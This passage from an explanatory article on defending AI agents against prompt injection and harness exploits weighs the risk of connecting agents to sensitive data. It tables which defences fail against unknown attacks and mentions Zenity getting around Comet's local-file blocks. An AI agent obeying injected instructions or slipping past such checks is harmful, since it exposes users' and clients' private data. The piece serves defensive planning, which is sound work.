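Willison thinks people who connect their own tools to an agent can stay safe only by avoiding the lethal trifecta. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker needs only one attack to get through. David C is less absolute, but he writes that a system may be a poor use of language models if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He repeats another person's rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The Record reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

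AI developers generally prefer to manage the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends running agents in sandboxes, giving them the least access they need and watching for unusual behaviour. A practical argument for this approach is that strict controls may annoy people into working with no controls at all. Anthropic's data show that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission requests switched off. Anthropic, which sells the agent, also reports that business users who have the automated check on produce about 25% more code changes, though the most active users may be more likely to turn it on.

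The two sides differ mainly over how much harm a failure would do and how likely one is. If the assistant saves Marta $10,000 a year and a theft would cost her and her clients $100,000, it is worth having if the yearly chance of theft is below 10%. If a theft would cost $5 million, the chance has to be below 0.2%. Published tests could support a judgement that the chance is below 10%, but they cannot support one that it is below 0.2% against a buyer who has practised on a copy of her assistant. The case for withholding access is therefore stronger for very sensitive data.

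### Which defences work against a secret exploit

The agent's maker will not have seen a purchased exploit, so defences that depend on recognising it are of little use. The exploit might rely on a prompt injection or a flaw in the harness, and some defences work against only one of these.

| Defence | Unknown prompt injection | Unknown harness flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking known attack texts | Little help | No help |
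| Training the model to resist | Some help, but the buyer can test the attack first | No help if the flaw bypasses the model |
| Installing updates | Little help | No help until someone reports the flaw |
| Never connecting sensitive data | Protects that data | Protects that data |
| CaMeL | Blocks new actions but not false information | May fail if the flaw is in the interpreter |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
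| User approval | Helps if the user notices | No help if the flaw skips the request |

Data that the agent cannot reach is safer than data protected only by the harness's rules. Zenity got around Perplexity's first two blocks on local files in Comet, but nobody could have used Comet to steal a file on a different computer.

Monitoring can also help against unknown attacks. David C expects attackers to need practice, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack early. A careful buyer would practise elsewhere, so monitoring is more useful against criminals than against intelligence agencies.

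If designs like CaMeL become common, prompt injections will lose much of their value, and buyers will have more reason to look for flaws in interpreters and harnesses. Those flaws suit brokers better, so stronger protection against injection could make the remaining agent exploits easier to trade.

### Ordinary users, companies and likely targets

Ordinary users mostly face criminals who send the same attack to thousands of people. They can let one agent browse the web in a browser that is not logged in to any accounts, and use a different agent for their mail. The mail agent should need approval to write to a new address, and no agent should be able to make payments without approval. Willison notes that makers usually fix leaks in their own products promptly but cannot protect people who combine tools from different sources.

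Companies can spend more on protection and have more to lose. An agent that reads outside messages should not also hold keys to the company's systems. Agents that run code should do so in a sandbox, although Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep because each new capability needs configuring. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends giving agents little access at first, adding more gradually, and keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them. After a hijack, a company should install the fix and replace every key the agent could read.

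Journalists, opposition politicians, and lawyers who represent people like them face buyers who already pay tens of thousands of euros to infect one phone. They should not connect an agent to any account that holds sources' or clients' messages, even if the agent passes every published test. They can still use an agent for public material through a separate account. Keeping agents out of private accounts removes only one way to attack them, because their phones remain a target.

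People's privacy also depends on who they write to. If Marta keeps her own mail away from agents but a colleague's assistant reads everything she sends him, an attacker who hijacks that assistant can read her messages to him. She can ask him to disconnect it, or send the most sensitive material through a channel that no assistant reads.
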